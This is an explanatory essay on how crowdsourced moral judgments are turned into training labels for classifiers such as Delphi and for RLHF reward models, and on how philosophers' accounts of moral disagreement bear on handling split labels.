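Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington released Delphi in October 2021. They trained it on the Commonsense Norm Bank, a set of about 1.7 million examples that they drew from five existing datasets. Each example has a judgment attached, but contributors to the five datasets had done quite different things. The counts below come from *Can Machines Learn Morality?*

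| Source | What contributors did | How the Delphi researchers made the label | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social Chemistry | Wrote rules of thumb, for instance that it's rude to run a blender at 5am | They used the judgment in the rule | 1,449,134 |
| Moral Stories | Wrote one moral and one immoral action to go with a given norm | They labelled the first good and the second bad | 144,000 |
| Scruples | Chose the less ethical of two actions | They kept the choice | 28,296 |
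| Social Bias Inference Corpus | Marked social media posts as offensive or lewd | They labelled the act of posting such things bad | 28,242 |
| ETHICS | Gave verdicts on short, deliberately uncontroversial scenarios | They kept the verdict | 20,948 |

Some of these labels don't record a moral judgment that anybody made. A contributor to Moral Stories who was asked to write an "immoral" action may have thought the action harmless, so her entry is better evidence of what she took the norm to forbid than of what she thought was wrong. Contributors to the Social Bias Inference Corpus judged that a post was offensive, and the Delphi researchers inferred from this that posting it was bad.

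People also gave fewer judgments than the total suggests. The researchers turned each action from Moral Stories into six examples by adding the situation and the person's intention, and by rephrasing each version as a question. The resulting 144,000 examples come from about 12,000 stories. Social Chemistry contains about 292,000 rules of thumb, and software generated more examples from them, partly by reversing them. For example, it turned the rule that it's okay to turn down trips you don't want to go on into the statement that this is wrong, with the answer "No, it's ok".

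Users can query Delphi in two main ways. They can enter a statement, such as "women cannot be scientists", and Delphi outputs agreement or disagreement. Or they can describe a situation, and Delphi outputs a short phrase such as "it's rude" and classifies the situation as positive, negative or discretionary (up to the individual).

### What the accuracy figure measures

*Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), the version published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, reports that Delphi's predictions match crowdworkers' labels on 92.8% of unseen examples from the Norm Bank. The figure seems to come instead from crowdworkers' ratings of Delphi's answers. It is the average of two results in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, 91.2% for situations and 94.3% for statements. For those results, the researchers showed each answer to three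 crowdworkers, asked whether it was plausible, and took the majority view.

Finding an answer plausible is less demanding than giving it. An evaluator could accept both "it's wrong" and "it's understandable" as answers about reading a partner's messages. The researchers also compared Delphi's classes with the original labels, which is a stricter test:

| Test | Delphi | Always giving the most common answer |
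|---|---|---|
| Situations, three classes | 80.4% | 40.6% |
| Situations, with positive and discretionary merged | 93.5% | 66.1% |
| Statements, agree or disagree | 98.0% | 50.0% |

When Delphi sorts situations into three classes, it gets nearly one in five wrong. Most of those errors disappear when the researchers merge what people call good with what they leave to the individual, so Delphi mainly confuses those two classes. This hardly matters to a developer who only wants to know whether people condemn an act, but it matters more to one who wants to know whether people regard the act as a moral question at all.

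Jiang and colleagues report that GPT-4, given no examples to learn from, agreed with the labels 79.5% of the time. OpenAI released that model in 2023, so the comparison with Delphi shows at most that general training had not by then produced the same level of agreement with these particular labels.

### Failures, and the standard each one breaks

Some of Delphi's answers are mistakes however we interpret the labels. It classed practising drums as "okay" at 12:00 and 12:15 but "rude" at 12:30. It classed genocide as wrong, but as okay "if it creates jobs". Hardly any annotators would give these answers, so they are bad predictions of opinion as well as bad moral verdicts.

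Whether some of Delphi's other answers count as failures depends on what it is supposed to predict. It called eating with the left hand in India normal, although many people there consider it unclean. That answer is an error if Delphi is supposed to predict the view of people in India, but it might be accurate as a prediction of what US crowdworkers would say.

Jiang and colleagues tested Delphi for prejudice on 8,094 statements that combined 38 human rights with 213 social identities, such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi disagreed with 1.3% of them, and with 6.07% of those about socio-economic groups. When the researchers changed "have" to "should have", the overall figure fell to 0.2%. The "have" wording can be read as a claim about how the world is, and poor people often can't exercise their rights, so the disagreements may not all reflect prejudice. The researchers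 still count each one as evidence of bias, on the stated assumption that everyone has all these rights. They therefore judged Delphi against their own moral view in this test, rather than against the annotators' labels.

They then trained an improved model, Delphi+, with answers to 78,131 queries from the public demonstration. At least three annotators saw each query with Delphi's answer and corrected the answer if they thought it was wrong. The failure rate on the human rights test fell from 1.3% to 0.7%. But annotators who start from a machine's answer may leave a doubtful one uncorrected, so these labels probably differ slightly from what the same people would have written on their own.

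### A description that looks like a verdict

Jiang and colleagues say they designed Delphi to predict people's moral judgments, not to prescribe a moral truth, and that they don't necessarily endorse the judgments in the Norm Bank. They base their approach on a procedure the philosopher John Rawls proposed in 1951, in which many people's judgments about cases are collected and searched for underlying patterns. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* argues that this approach avoids taking a position on the nature of morality. If there are objective moral truths, refining common judgments may lead towards them, as science started from ordinary perception. If morality is a human construct, the procedure still gives a consistent picture of what many people think.

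This is a fair defence of collecting the data, but it leaves the meaning of Delphi's output unclear. The same paper contrasts the descriptive sentence "People think abandoning babies is bad" with the prescriptive "abandoning babies is bad". Delphi's answers have the second form. A careful user could read "It's bad" as short for "most people would call it bad", much as Ayer allowed a purely sociological use of moral words, but the answer contains no instruction to read it that way.

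Delphi's training treats judgments as right answers too. Each example pairs a situation with one answer, and training raises the probability of that answer. The researchers call the Norm Bank a "moral textbook" and report how often Delphi predicts the "correct" judgment. This doesn't commit them to moral realism, because a descriptive question can also have a correct answer. But if 60 of 100 people would call the message-reading wrong, the correct description is that 60% would say so. A model that outputs "It's wrong" gives the majority's verdict and leaves out the other 40 people.

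Delphi+ is a partial exception. Its developers kept annotators' differing answers to the same query, so the model's probabilities could come closer to the share of annotators who gave each answer. A user who sees only the most probable phrase still can't tell a 60% majority from unanimous agreement.

### The objections of Talat and colleagues

Talat, Blix and colleagues published a detailed critique, *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), within weeks of Delphi's release, and later a peer-reviewed version, *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (2022). They complain that Delphi conflates different kinds of judgment. It answered "It's bad" about drinking soy milk with a soy allergy, which is sound medical advice but hardly a moral criticism. It answered "you shouldn't" both for a Mormon who drinks coffee and for a pregnant woman who does. Even "should I do my homework?"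 can be about what someone wants, what would serve her goals or what the rules require, and only the last might be an ethical question.

Jiang and colleagues reply that they deliberately included a wide range of social judgments because some moral psychologists deny that there is a coherent line between moral and conventional norms. That helps with the religious rule and etiquette, but not with the soy milk, since a warning about somebody's health is neither a moral nor a conventional norm.

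Talat and colleagues also doubt that anyone could say what a representative sample of morally significant situations would be. A pollster can define the population of US adults, but nobody has a list of all the situations that call for moral judgment. The Delphi papers show that the Norm Bank covers many everyday topics and acknowledge that its annotators were mostly educated, white and American, but neither point answers the objection. The choice of situations directly affects the measured accuracy of both classifiers and reward models. Suppose a classifier is right about 95% of easy cases and 60% of contested ones. Its accuracy is 93% if 6% of the test cases are contested, and 84.5% if 30% are.

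Their most philosophical objection is to averaging moral opinions. They recall a contest in which the average guess of an ox's weight came very close. They argue that morality is not an empirical question like the weight of an ox, which anyone can check, and that treating the average moral opinion as correct is a category error. They add that prejudice against Roma people is common in much of Europe, and the majority view in some areas, yet they consider discrimination against Roma unethical.

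The Roma example is the stronger part of the argument, and it doesn't depend on the claim about category errors. Realists and quasi-realists can both call the majority mistaken. The example rules out taking the majority view to be right *because* it is the majority view.

Talat and colleagues say in their critique that the Norm Bank's labels came from a majority vote among three annotators. This detail is doubtful, because the Delphi papers describe that vote as a step in evaluating Delphi's answers. The averaging happens mostly in training, when the model fits many individual labels at once.

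Talat and colleagues argue that a system that generates moral judgments cannot be merely descriptive, because to give a moral judgment is to prescribe. Conflicting judgments, which are expected in a description of a population, are contradictions in a set of prescriptions. Their argument seems right about a system that outputs "It's wrong", but not about every model trained on the same data. A model that outputs "about 60% of US crowdworkers would call this wrong" makes an ordinary prediction, which a user can accept while disagreeing with the 60%.

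Jiang and colleagues accept that crowdsourced morality contains shared prejudices, and they note that Rawls later wanted general principles to correct judgments about cases. To show how this might work, they built a hybrid system that combines Delphi's answers with rules drawn from the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as "do not kill". The system identifies logical conflicts among these judgments and chooses the answer that best resolves them. Accuracy rose by 3.7% on morally charged queries meant to make Delphi err, and fell by 2.0% on the Norm Bank. Some loss is unsurprising, because rules that override annotators' judgments will lower a score that measures agreement with them.

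Delphi's researchers also say that it is not ready to be an authority on how people should act, but they did use it to guide a language model. The language model wrote five possible continuations of a story, and Delphi gave each one a probability of being morally positive and a probability of being negative. The researchers subtracted the negative probability from the positive one and generally kept the continuation with the highest result. Here, a prediction of people's judgments decides what another model writes, as a reward model's score does.

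### Two reward models from 2022

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT, an early OpenAI language model trained to follow instructions. The researchers hired about 40 contractors after a screening test that measured, among other things, how often candidates agreed with them about which texts were sensitive and which outputs were better. This fits what Coyne calls the extension role, since candidates who judged differently from the researchers were less likely to be hired.

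The contractors ranked four to nine outputs for each prompt, giving 6 to 36 comparisons. They agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A second group, who had not taken the screening test and supplied no training data, agreed 77.3% of the time, so the screening can't explain much of the agreement. The researchers then followed the usual RLHF steps, with a penalty for moving the language model too far from its starting point.

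Anthropic took a looser approach in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Bai, Jones and colleagues asked crowdworkers to talk to a model and choose between two replies at each turn. In some conversations, workers picked the more helpful reply. In others, they tried to provoke the model and picked the more *harmful* reply, and the developers trained against that choice. The researchers say they wanted to test a training method, not to define "helpful" and "harmless", so they mostly let workers interpret the words themselves. The researchers agreed with the workers only about 63% of the time. As at OpenAI, a score learned from these choices became the reward for training the chatbot, with a similar penalty.

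OpenAI's 72.6% is agreement among contractors, while Anthropic's 63% is agreement between researchers and workers, so the gap doesn't show that screening or clearer instructions made the difference. Guessing would produce 50% agreement in either case.

Neither company claimed to have measured moral truth. Ouyang and colleagues write that InstructGPT reflects the preferences of their contractors, of the researchers who wrote the instructions and, to some extent, of the customers who supplied prompts. They don't present these people as the right source of preferences. They also report that, to save money, most comparisons were labelled by only one contractor, and they warn that the average preference may be a poor target where people disagree. With one label per comparison, a developer usually can't tell where people disagree.

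### The two designs on one item

Suppose that a developer applies both designs to the message-reading and keeps all 100 labels, split 60 to 40.

| | Delphi-style classifier | Preference-trained reward model |
|---|---|---|
| What people judge | The act of reading a partner's messages without asking | Two replies to a user who asks whether this is all right |
| What the training loss penalises | A low probability for the recorded verdict | A low probability for the recorded choice |
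| What the model outputs | A verdict, such as "It's wrong" | A score for each reply |
| What counts as accurate | Giving the recorded verdict, or one that evaluators find plausible | Giving the chosen reply the higher score |
| Where the 60/40 split goes | Into a 60% probability, which the verdict hides | Into a score gap of 0.41 |
| What a second system learns to produce | Texts in which nobody reads a partner's messages | Replies that call it wrong |

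The losses differ less than the names "classification" and "preference learning" suggest. With these 100 labels, both are lowest when the model predicts 60%. The mathematics therefore doesn't make one design a model of facts and the other a model of preferences. The designs differ in the question people answered and in what the developer does with the result.

A classifier can label a single act, whereas an ordinary reward model's scores only compare replies. But the reward model is more useful to a chatbot developer, because it is trained on people's judgments of replies. An annotator who picks the reply that doesn't condemn the message-reading may dislike preachy chatbots, so her choice is weak evidence about the act.

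The accuracy figures of the two designs aren't comparable either. Ouyang and colleagues' reward models chose the same output as a contractor about 72% of the time, compared with Delphi's 92.8%, but each label in their test was one person's choice between outputs that were often close. Contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. If every comparison had the same split, that rate would imply a split of roughly 84 to 16, and even a model that always sided with the majority would match only about 84% of choices. In the message-reading example, no model of either kind can match more than 60 of the 100 labels, but a model that matched those 60 would score 100% against the majority verdict.

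Once a score becomes a training target, the fate of the split depends on the penalty that keeps the chatbot near its starting point. In theory, full optimisation changes the odds between two replies like this:

odds after training = odds before training × e^(gap / β)

Here β is the weight of the penalty. If the chatbot was equally likely to give either reply at the start, and the gap is ln(0.6/0.4), the result is:

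| Penalty weight β | Odds in favour of "it's wrong" | Share of replies that say so |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| 0.1 | 58 to 1 | 98% |
| 0.02 | About 640 million to 1 | Practically all |

Ouyang and colleagues used a weight of 0.02. Real training moves toward the theoretical result but stops well short of it. A developer who regards the labels as preferences and wants the chatbot's answers to reflect the split would need a weight of about 1, but a weight that high would also limit how much the chatbot learns from comparisons where nearly everyone agrees. A developer who regards the labels as belief reports may be happy for the minority answer to disappear if she trusts the majority.

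Picking the best of several texts by Delphi-style score involves no such setting. The highest-scoring text is chosen, however small its lead.

### When a model makes the comparison

Since 2022, developers have handed many comparisons to language models. Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) set the pattern. People still compared replies for helpfulness, but a model labelled harmlessness in four steps:

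1. The developers show a language model a conversation, two possible replies and one written principle, which they draw at random from a list of 16.
2. They ask which reply fits the principle better and record the probability that the model gives to each.
3. They train a reward model with those probabilities as labels, together with the human comparisons.
4. They train the chatbot to raise the reward model's score.

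A label of 60% now means one model's confidence in its answer to one question, rather than a share of people or the chance that a majority is right. It can mean even less than that. When Anthropic's researchers let the model reason step by step before it answered, its probabilities came out close to 0% or 100%, and the researchers got better results by limiting the probabilities to between 40% and 60%. Someone who later found a 60/40 label in that data might think it showed a divided public when it was only a result of the limit.

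Asking the same model a thousand times doesn't help much either, because the answers share its errors. Drawing on several principles adds some variety, though the same model interprets all of them.

Whether such a label is a report depends on the principle. For *Deliberative Alignment* (2024), Guan, Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI gave a judging model the text of the company's safety policies and used its scores to train other models. Whether a reply complies with a written policy is a question with better and worse answers, and a human expert on the policy can check them. This resembles the company-policy version of the question about Robin. But under some of the principles in *Constitutional AI*, the model has to choose the more ethical reply. The text doesn't determine which reply that is, so the choice depends on what the model absorbed from human writing and from earlier rounds of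 human labels. No particular person made the resulting judgment. Talat and colleagues made a similar complaint about Delphi, that the crowdworkers can't control or answer for the verdicts a model assembles from their work.

The companies' own documents suggest that people now have most influence through writing the principles used to train models. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models, a long statement of the character and values it wants them to have. According to the announcement, Claude uses the constitution to produce training data, including rankings of possible replies. These rankings reflect the judgment of the Anthropic staff who wrote the constitution, as interpreted by an earlier Claude model. The announcement doesn't give the proportion of comparisons that Claude makes.

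Public opinion can still enter when a company writes the principles its model is trained on. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles, and trained an experimental model on the result. In 2025 OpenAI surveyed about 1,000 people in various countries about how its models should behave. It compared their answers with its Model Spec, the public document that sets out the behaviour it wants, and changed some passages. Participants voted on rules or sample behaviour, and a 60/40 split could change a sentence in a document without appearing in any later label. A developer who wants to preserve disagreement therefore has to look at how the company settled the wording, because the comparisons no longer contain that disagreement.

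Anthropic's constitution uses words such as "good" and "ethical" in their ordinary sense, with whatever status the correct metaethics gives them, and allows that moral talk may turn out to be expressive, culturally contingent or confused. Like the Delphi researchers, Anthropic declines to choose between realism and its rivals. An expressivist can accept this and add that the staff who chose the principles expressed their own attitudes by choosing them, even if each resulting label only reports what the principles imply.

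## Working out what annotators disagree about and what to do with it

The 60 annotators who say it is wrong to read the messages and the 40 who do not may disagree about what partners owe each other, or they may have pictured different couples. If they pictured different couples, the developer can add the missing detail and ask again. If they picture the same couple and still give different labels, more detail may not help, and she has to decide whose labels to use or how to combine them.

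### Disagreement in belief and disagreement in attitude

The developer needs a distinction drawn by Charles Stevenson, an early expressivist, between disagreement in belief and disagreement in attitude. Two people disagree in belief when their beliefs can't both be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson* gives the example of a couple, one of whom remembers their anniversary as being in June and the other in July. Two people disagree in attitude when they are for or against things in ways that can't both be satisfied. In Stevenson's own example, two people want to dine together, but one wants a restaurant with music and the other wants a quiet one.

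People can disagree in attitude while agreeing on the facts. Stevenson imagines a boy named John who agrees with his mother about the dangers of football. He wants to play anyway, and she doesn't want him to. But people who disagree *about* attitudes disagree in belief, as when two annotators disagree about whether most people disapprove of reading a partner's messages.

Moral disputes usually involve both belief and attitude. When a union asks for higher wages and a company refuses, they may also disagree about how far the cost of living has risen or how much the company could afford. Stevenson held that the conflict of attitudes makes the dispute a moral one. The ethical issue remains if the two sides settle every factual question but still want different wages. It ends once they want the same wage, even if they still disagree about the cost of living.

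Cognitivists can accept that some moral disputes continue after people agree on the ordinary facts, but they would say those people still have conflicting beliefs about what is wrong. The developer can therefore use Stevenson's distinction without deciding whether expressivism is true.

Labels alone don't show what kind of disagreement annotators have. Stevenson describes a chess expert who opens weakly against a novice. An onlooker can't tell whether the expert is being kind or thinks the move is strong. A change in either his beliefs or his wishes could change his choice, even if the other stayed the same. A developer can apply this idea to labels by changing what annotators believe about a story and seeing whether their verdicts change.

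### When a clash of attitudes is a disagreement

Two people can have different tastes without disagreeing. If one likes coriander and the other doesn't, each can eat what they like. Expressivists therefore have to explain why a clash of moral attitudes is a disagreement and not just a difference.

Stevenson and Blackburn hold that two people disagree in attitude when their attitudes can't both be satisfied. Blackburn's example is a couple who disagree about whether to permit smoking in their house. Bex-Priestley and Shemmer (2017), in *A Normative Theory of Disagreement*, object that two badminton opponents both want to win and can't both do so, yet they don't disagree about anything.

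Stevenson sometimes added that people disagree only if at least one of them has a motive to change or question the other's attitude. Bex-Priestley and Shemmer think this condition is too strong, since two people can disagree without caring whether the other changes her mind. Annotators who never meet would rarely satisfy it. The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests that Stevenson had in mind the activity of *having* a disagreement, and that people can be in a state of disagreement without engaging in that activity. This would normally be true of annotators who disagree.

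Gibbard holds that two people disagree if they plan incompatible actions for the same circumstances, including those of being somebody else. By this test the badminton players don't disagree, because each plans to try to win from either side of the net. But suppose Linda plans never to have an abortion and Isha doesn't rule it out. Both can carry out their plans. Gibbard acknowledges that this could look like a mere difference in personal characteristics, such as hair colour.

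Gibbard replies that people work out together how to live. They borrow plans from people they trust, as they do beliefs, and they reconsider a plan when someone sensible has made a different one. They would lose this benefit if they treated other people's plans only as facts about those people. Gibbard accepts that this argument has a limit. If two people have no way left to work towards agreement, they may have no reason to treat their difference as a disagreement. Bex-Priestley and Shemmer reject that result, because Linda and Isha seem to disagree about abortion however entrenched their views are.

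Under Michael Ridge's proposed test, two people disagree about what someone should do if, speaking honestly, candidly and without hypocrisy, they would give her conflicting advice. Bex-Priestley and Shemmer reply that people don't always advise what they think right. Someone may think a killing wrong and still refuse to advise against it, because he wants the would-be killer to decide against it herself. Annotators who think the message-reading wrong but don't want chatbots to moralise are in a similar position.

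Bex-Priestley and Shemmer hold that people disagree when they share a project and, given that project, their different attitudes imply that at least one of them has reason to change their mind. Whether someone has such a reason is a normative question. On this view, annotators deciding together what one chatbot should tell everybody could disagree even about its tone, whereas people who choose different tones for their own chatbots probably aren't disagreeing.

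A good account of disagreement also has to treat morality and taste differently. Eriksson pointed out in 2016 that when two people differ over whether chocolate is delicious, neither seems to be at fault, but in a moral dispute at least one of them does. A clash of attitudes is therefore a poor account of moral disagreement if such clashes normally seem faultless, and a poor account of disagreement about taste if they don't. One response uses the difference described earlier, that holding a moral attitude involves demanding something of other people, while liking something does not.

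None of these replies has ended the debate. Dreier (2009), in *Relativism (and Expressivism) and the Problem of Disagreement*, thinks that even Gibbard's formal model leaves expressivists having to explain what disagreement is. The developer can make progress without solving this problem, because she mainly needs to know which labels would change if the annotators had the same facts.

### Three annotators and two labels

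Suppose three annotators read a story in which Robin looks through a partner's messages without asking. They aren't told whether the couple had agreed to share their phones.

- A assumes that they never agreed to this, and she accepts a norm against reading a partner's messages without such an agreement. She labels the act "wrong".
- B accepts the same norm but assumes that they had agreed. He labels it "not wrong".
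- C assumes, like A, that they never agreed, but he accepts no such norm. He also labels it "not wrong".

A and B disagree in belief, while A and C disagree in attitude. Gibbard's pairs of a possible world and a set of norms, introduced earlier, make the difference easy to see:

| | The norms forbid reading without an agreement | The norms do not forbid it |
|---|---|---|
| The couple had no agreement | Wrong (A) | Not wrong (C) |
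| The couple had an agreement | Not wrong (B) | Not wrong (nobody here) |

If these are the only possibilities, "wrong" is a more informative label than "not wrong". Only one cell of the table produces it, so the developer can infer both what A assumed and which norm she accepts. The other three cells all produce "not wrong", so the developer can't tell B and C apart from their labels, even though they disagree about both the facts and the norm.

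The annotators vote two to one for "not wrong". But A and B accept the norm, and A and C think the couple had no agreement. If the developer had asked about the norm and the facts separately and taken a majority vote on each, she would have concluded that Robin acted wrongly. Theorists of group decisions call this the discursive dilemma. Adding annotators doesn't remove it, because the same pattern can occur with 300 people in three equal groups.

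Which detail the developer adds also affects what she learns. If she says the couple had no agreement, B should change to "wrong" and C should not. If she says they did have one, A should change to "not wrong", and all three will give the same label. A and C would still disagree about the norm, but the labels for this story would no longer show it.

### Supplying the missing fact

The following procedure uses this idea to estimate how much of a split comes from different assumptions. It is a suggestion, not an established test.

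1. Collect labels for the original story, and ask some annotators to explain theirs. Look for a fact that they have filled in differently.
2. Divide the annotators at random into two groups.
3. Show one group the story again with the fact added, and ask for a new label.
4. Show the other group the story again with an irrelevant sentence of similar length, such as what floor the couple live on, and ask for a new label.
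5. Afterwards, ask both groups whether the couple had agreed to share their phones, to check that people noticed the added fact and believed it.
6. Compare how the labels changed in the two groups.

The comparison group is necessary because some people change their answer whenever they see an item again. The irrelevant sentence changes this group's text too, so annotators in both groups have some reason to reconsider.

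The explanations in step 1 help because not every fact matters. The make of the phone, for example, is unlikely to affect anyone's verdict on Robin. According to a chapter summary from Oxford University Press, Stevenson held that people's attitudes determine which beliefs are relevant to an ethical dispute.

Suppose that the developer has 200 annotators, 100 in each group, and that both groups first split 60/40. The invented results are as follows:

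| Group | First labels (wrong/not wrong) | Changed to "wrong" | Changed to "not wrong" | Second labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Told that the couple had no agreement | 60/40 | 27 | 2 | 85/15 |
| Given an irrelevant sentence | 60/40 | 4 | 4 | 60/40 |

The share who say "wrong" is 25 percentage points higher in the group that received the fact. With groups of this size, the true effect could plausibly be between about 13 and 37 points. Most of the original dissent therefore seems to have come from annotators like B. The developer can't be sure whether a given annotator is like B, since four people in the other group also changed to "wrong" without learning anything relevant.

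The 15 who still say "not wrong" may include people like C, but the result doesn't prove that all of them reject the norm. Some may have missed the new sentence, which step 5 would reveal. Others may have assumed a different fact, such as that Robin feared violence, or may accept the norm with an exception for serious suspicion. The developer can repeat the procedure with these facts. Each time the group of dissenters shrinks, she has better reason to think that the rest disagree in attitude, although she can never list every fact that might matter to someone.

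Even if all 15 reject the norm, this doesn't show that they are mistaken, that the 85 are right, or that all 85 have the same reason. Some of the 85 may think that reading a partner's messages is wrong even when the couple have agreed to it. The developer could test this by telling a third group that the couple had agreed to it.

The developer should attach the 85/15 split only to the new story, because 60/40 is still the correct record of how people judged the original. A user who asks a chatbot about reading a partner's messages will also often leave out whether the couple had an agreement. If most of the annotators' disagreement came from that missing fact, the chatbot can ask about it or answer for both cases.

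### Whether items, annotators or the form of the question cause disagreement

Supplying a fact tests one possible cause of disagreement. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, compared three others: the items themselves, the choice of annotators and the form of the question. They took 720 conversations from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, each with two possible final replies. Thirty-three people on a graduate computer science course rated replies for quality from 1 to 5 and, at a different time, said which of the two was better, if either. Two people labelled each item.

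To compare the two tasks, the researchers treated the reply with the higher rating as the one that the annotator preferred. They also calculated a weighted kappa, a version of the agreement measure described earlier that counts opposite choices as worse than a choice against "neither":

| Who is compared | Same preference | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Two people, both rating | 54% | 0.38 |
| Two people, both comparing | 59% | 0.40 |
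| One person's ratings and her own comparisons | 60% | 0.50 |

Annotators thus agreed with themselves across the two tasks only a little more than they agreed with somebody else on the same task. Much of the apparent disagreement between people could therefore come from the form of the question, or from individuals answering differently on different days. The study can't separate these explanations because it lacked a group that did the same task twice, like the comparison group in the procedure above.

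Dsouza and Kovatchev also found that people disagreed sharply about different items in the two tasks. About 10% of items produced sharp disagreement in the ratings and 13% in the comparisons, but the two sets had an overlap score of only 0.25, where 1 would mean they were identical. The researchers conclude that disagreement depends more on the design of the task than on the items. This may be too strong, because with only two labels per item, one careless answer can make an item look divided. The sets would probably have differed somewhat even if people had repeated the same task.

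On the choice of annotators, the study compared people with language models rather than different groups of people with each other. The models were small by current standards, with at most 8 billion parameters. They mostly agreed strongly with one another, but the items that divided them were almost never the ones that divided people. A developer who used several such models to find contentious items in this dataset would therefore have missed most of the human disagreement.

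The instructions also left "quality" undefined to encourage a range of interpretations, and the question was not specifically moral. The results are a reason to test the form of a moral question before attributing disagreement to the item or the annotators. They don't show how much the question's form, the item and the annotators each contribute to moral disagreement in general.

### What different treatments keep

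After adding the missing facts and checking the question, the developer still has to decide what to do with the remaining disagreement. A majority label discards it, and a percentage records only how large it is. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) argue that someone making a decision usually also needs to know who disagrees and why.

Their method starts with a model that predicts how each annotator would label a new text. The model combines information about the text, the annotator and the groups she belongs to. The developer then specifies a jury, for instance twelve people of whom six are women. The system draws many juries that fit the description, predicts each juror's rating, averages the ratings within each jury and reports the median of these averages. It can also find the smallest change to the jury's make-up that would reverse the verdict.

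Gordon and colleagues tried this on 107,620 social media comments, each rated by five people for toxicity from 0 to 4. They asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries, and the moderators chose 2.9 times as many non-white jurors and 31.5 times as many non-binary jurors as the dataset would have supplied by default. These juries changed 14% of the classifications. The system's predictions of individual jurors' ratings were off by 0.62 points on average, compared with 1.05 for a standard model that predicts the same rating for everyone.

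The 14% shows that the choice of jurors affects the outcome, but not that the new outcomes are better. The developer has to defend her choice of jury, and it is unclear which jury would be right for Robin's case. She might reserve seats for people whose partners have read their messages, or for people who have discovered an affair by reading a partner's messages, and each choice probably favours a different verdict.

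Jury learning is also better at identifying who disagrees than why they disagree. B and C could be the same age and sex and give the same label. A model of each annotator can tell them apart only if they have also labelled stories that state whether the couple had an agreement. Dsouza and Kovatchev describe a related method by Poddar and colleagues (2024), who train reward models to distinguish users with divergent preferences without group labels. This method would have the same problem if the stories left out the relevant facts.

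Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, studied what an ordinary reward model's single score represents when annotators differ in ways that aren't in the model's input. These differences, which they call hidden context, include an annotator's identity, her mood and the standard she was applying. What she assumed about Robin would also count.

They prove that a Bradley-Terry model then ranks replies by their Borda count, which is the average share of comparisons that a reply wins against the others. The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a model that can give any reply any score. This ranking can be surprising. Suppose 100 annotators compare three replies to Robin, one that condemns the message-reading, one that is neutral and one that approves. Sixty prefer them in that order, and the other 40 like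 the neutral reply best and the condemning reply least.

| Reply | Wins against the condemning reply | Wins against the neutral reply | Wins against the approving reply | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condemning | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Neutral | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Approving | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The neutral reply gets the highest score because everyone prefers it to the approving reply, even though 60% of annotators prefer the condemning reply to it. If the developer had left the approving reply out of the data, the condemning reply would have come first. The ranking therefore depends partly on which replies she included.

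Siththaranjan and colleagues note that annotators can have an incentive to misreport their preferences. In this example, if the 60 pretended to like the neutral reply least, its average would fall to 40% and the condemning reply would win with 60%. Annotators seldom know enough about the other replies and annotators to do this, but an organised group might.

The score can also give too little weight to a minority with a lot at stake. In the researchers' example, a chatbot advises school students about university admissions, and most of its users come from richer families. They slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. If 80% of users each lose 1 point of benefit when the chatbot mentions the grant and the other 20% each gain 20, mentioning it raises the average benefit by 3.2 points, but an answer that mentions it loses 80% of comparisons.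 Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. They also warn that giving more weight to the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

Their alternative, distributional preference learning, gives each reply a range of possible scores instead of a single one. In one version the model learns an average μ and a spread σ for each reply, and the chance that an annotator prefers reply *a* to reply *b* is

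P(*a* over *b*) = Φ((μ(*a*) − μ(*b*)) / √(σ(*a*)² + σ(*b*)²))

Here Φ turns the result into a probability using the normal curve. The researchers use the fitted model to calculate *r*², the proportion of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the replies; the rest comes from hidden context.

They tested the method on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness labels, without telling the model which kind each label was. This version's *r*² was 0.89 for the helpfulness labels alone and 0.77 for the harmlessness labels alone, but 0.53 for the two together. The method detected a division in the labels but not its cause. A low *r*² could equally come from different assumptions, different norms or careless answers.

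The researchers also used the spread to make the scores more cautious by rating each reply near the bottom of its range. They tested this on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful reply. The standard model trained on both kinds of label scored the harmful reply above a safe one for 25.1% of the prompts. The best cautious model did so for 13.4%, though its accuracy in judging helpfulness was two percentage points lower. Without the caution, the distributional models did worse than the standard one, at 30.5% and 32.1%, so the improvement came from how the researchers used the spread. Scoring this way lets strong objections from a few people count heavily against a reply. This seems reasonable for instructions that could get someone hurt, but it could let a small group block any reply about a contested moral question.

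For the three annotators, the treatments compare like this:

| Treatment | Result | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Majority label | "Not wrong" | A's dissent, and the fact that most of them accept the norm |
| Percentage | 33% say "wrong" | Who said so and why |
| One model per annotator | A separate prediction for each | A way to reach one decision |
| Jury learning | The verdict of whichever jury the developer chooses | A reason to choose that jury |
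| Distributional preference learning | A wide range of scores for a reply that condemns Robin | What causes the spread |

### Why a clash of attitudes does not justify averaging

Suppose the developer has supplied every fact she can think of and 15 annotators still disagree with the other 85. If she accepts expressivism, she may be tempted to reason that this is only a clash of attitudes, so nobody is mistaken and she should average the two views.

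But quasi-realism allows A and C each to call the other mistaken. As Streumer explains, someone who called both judgments true would have to disapprove of the act and tolerate it at the same time, and these attitudes are incompatible. If the developer says that neither is mistaken, she also takes a position that both A and C may reject.

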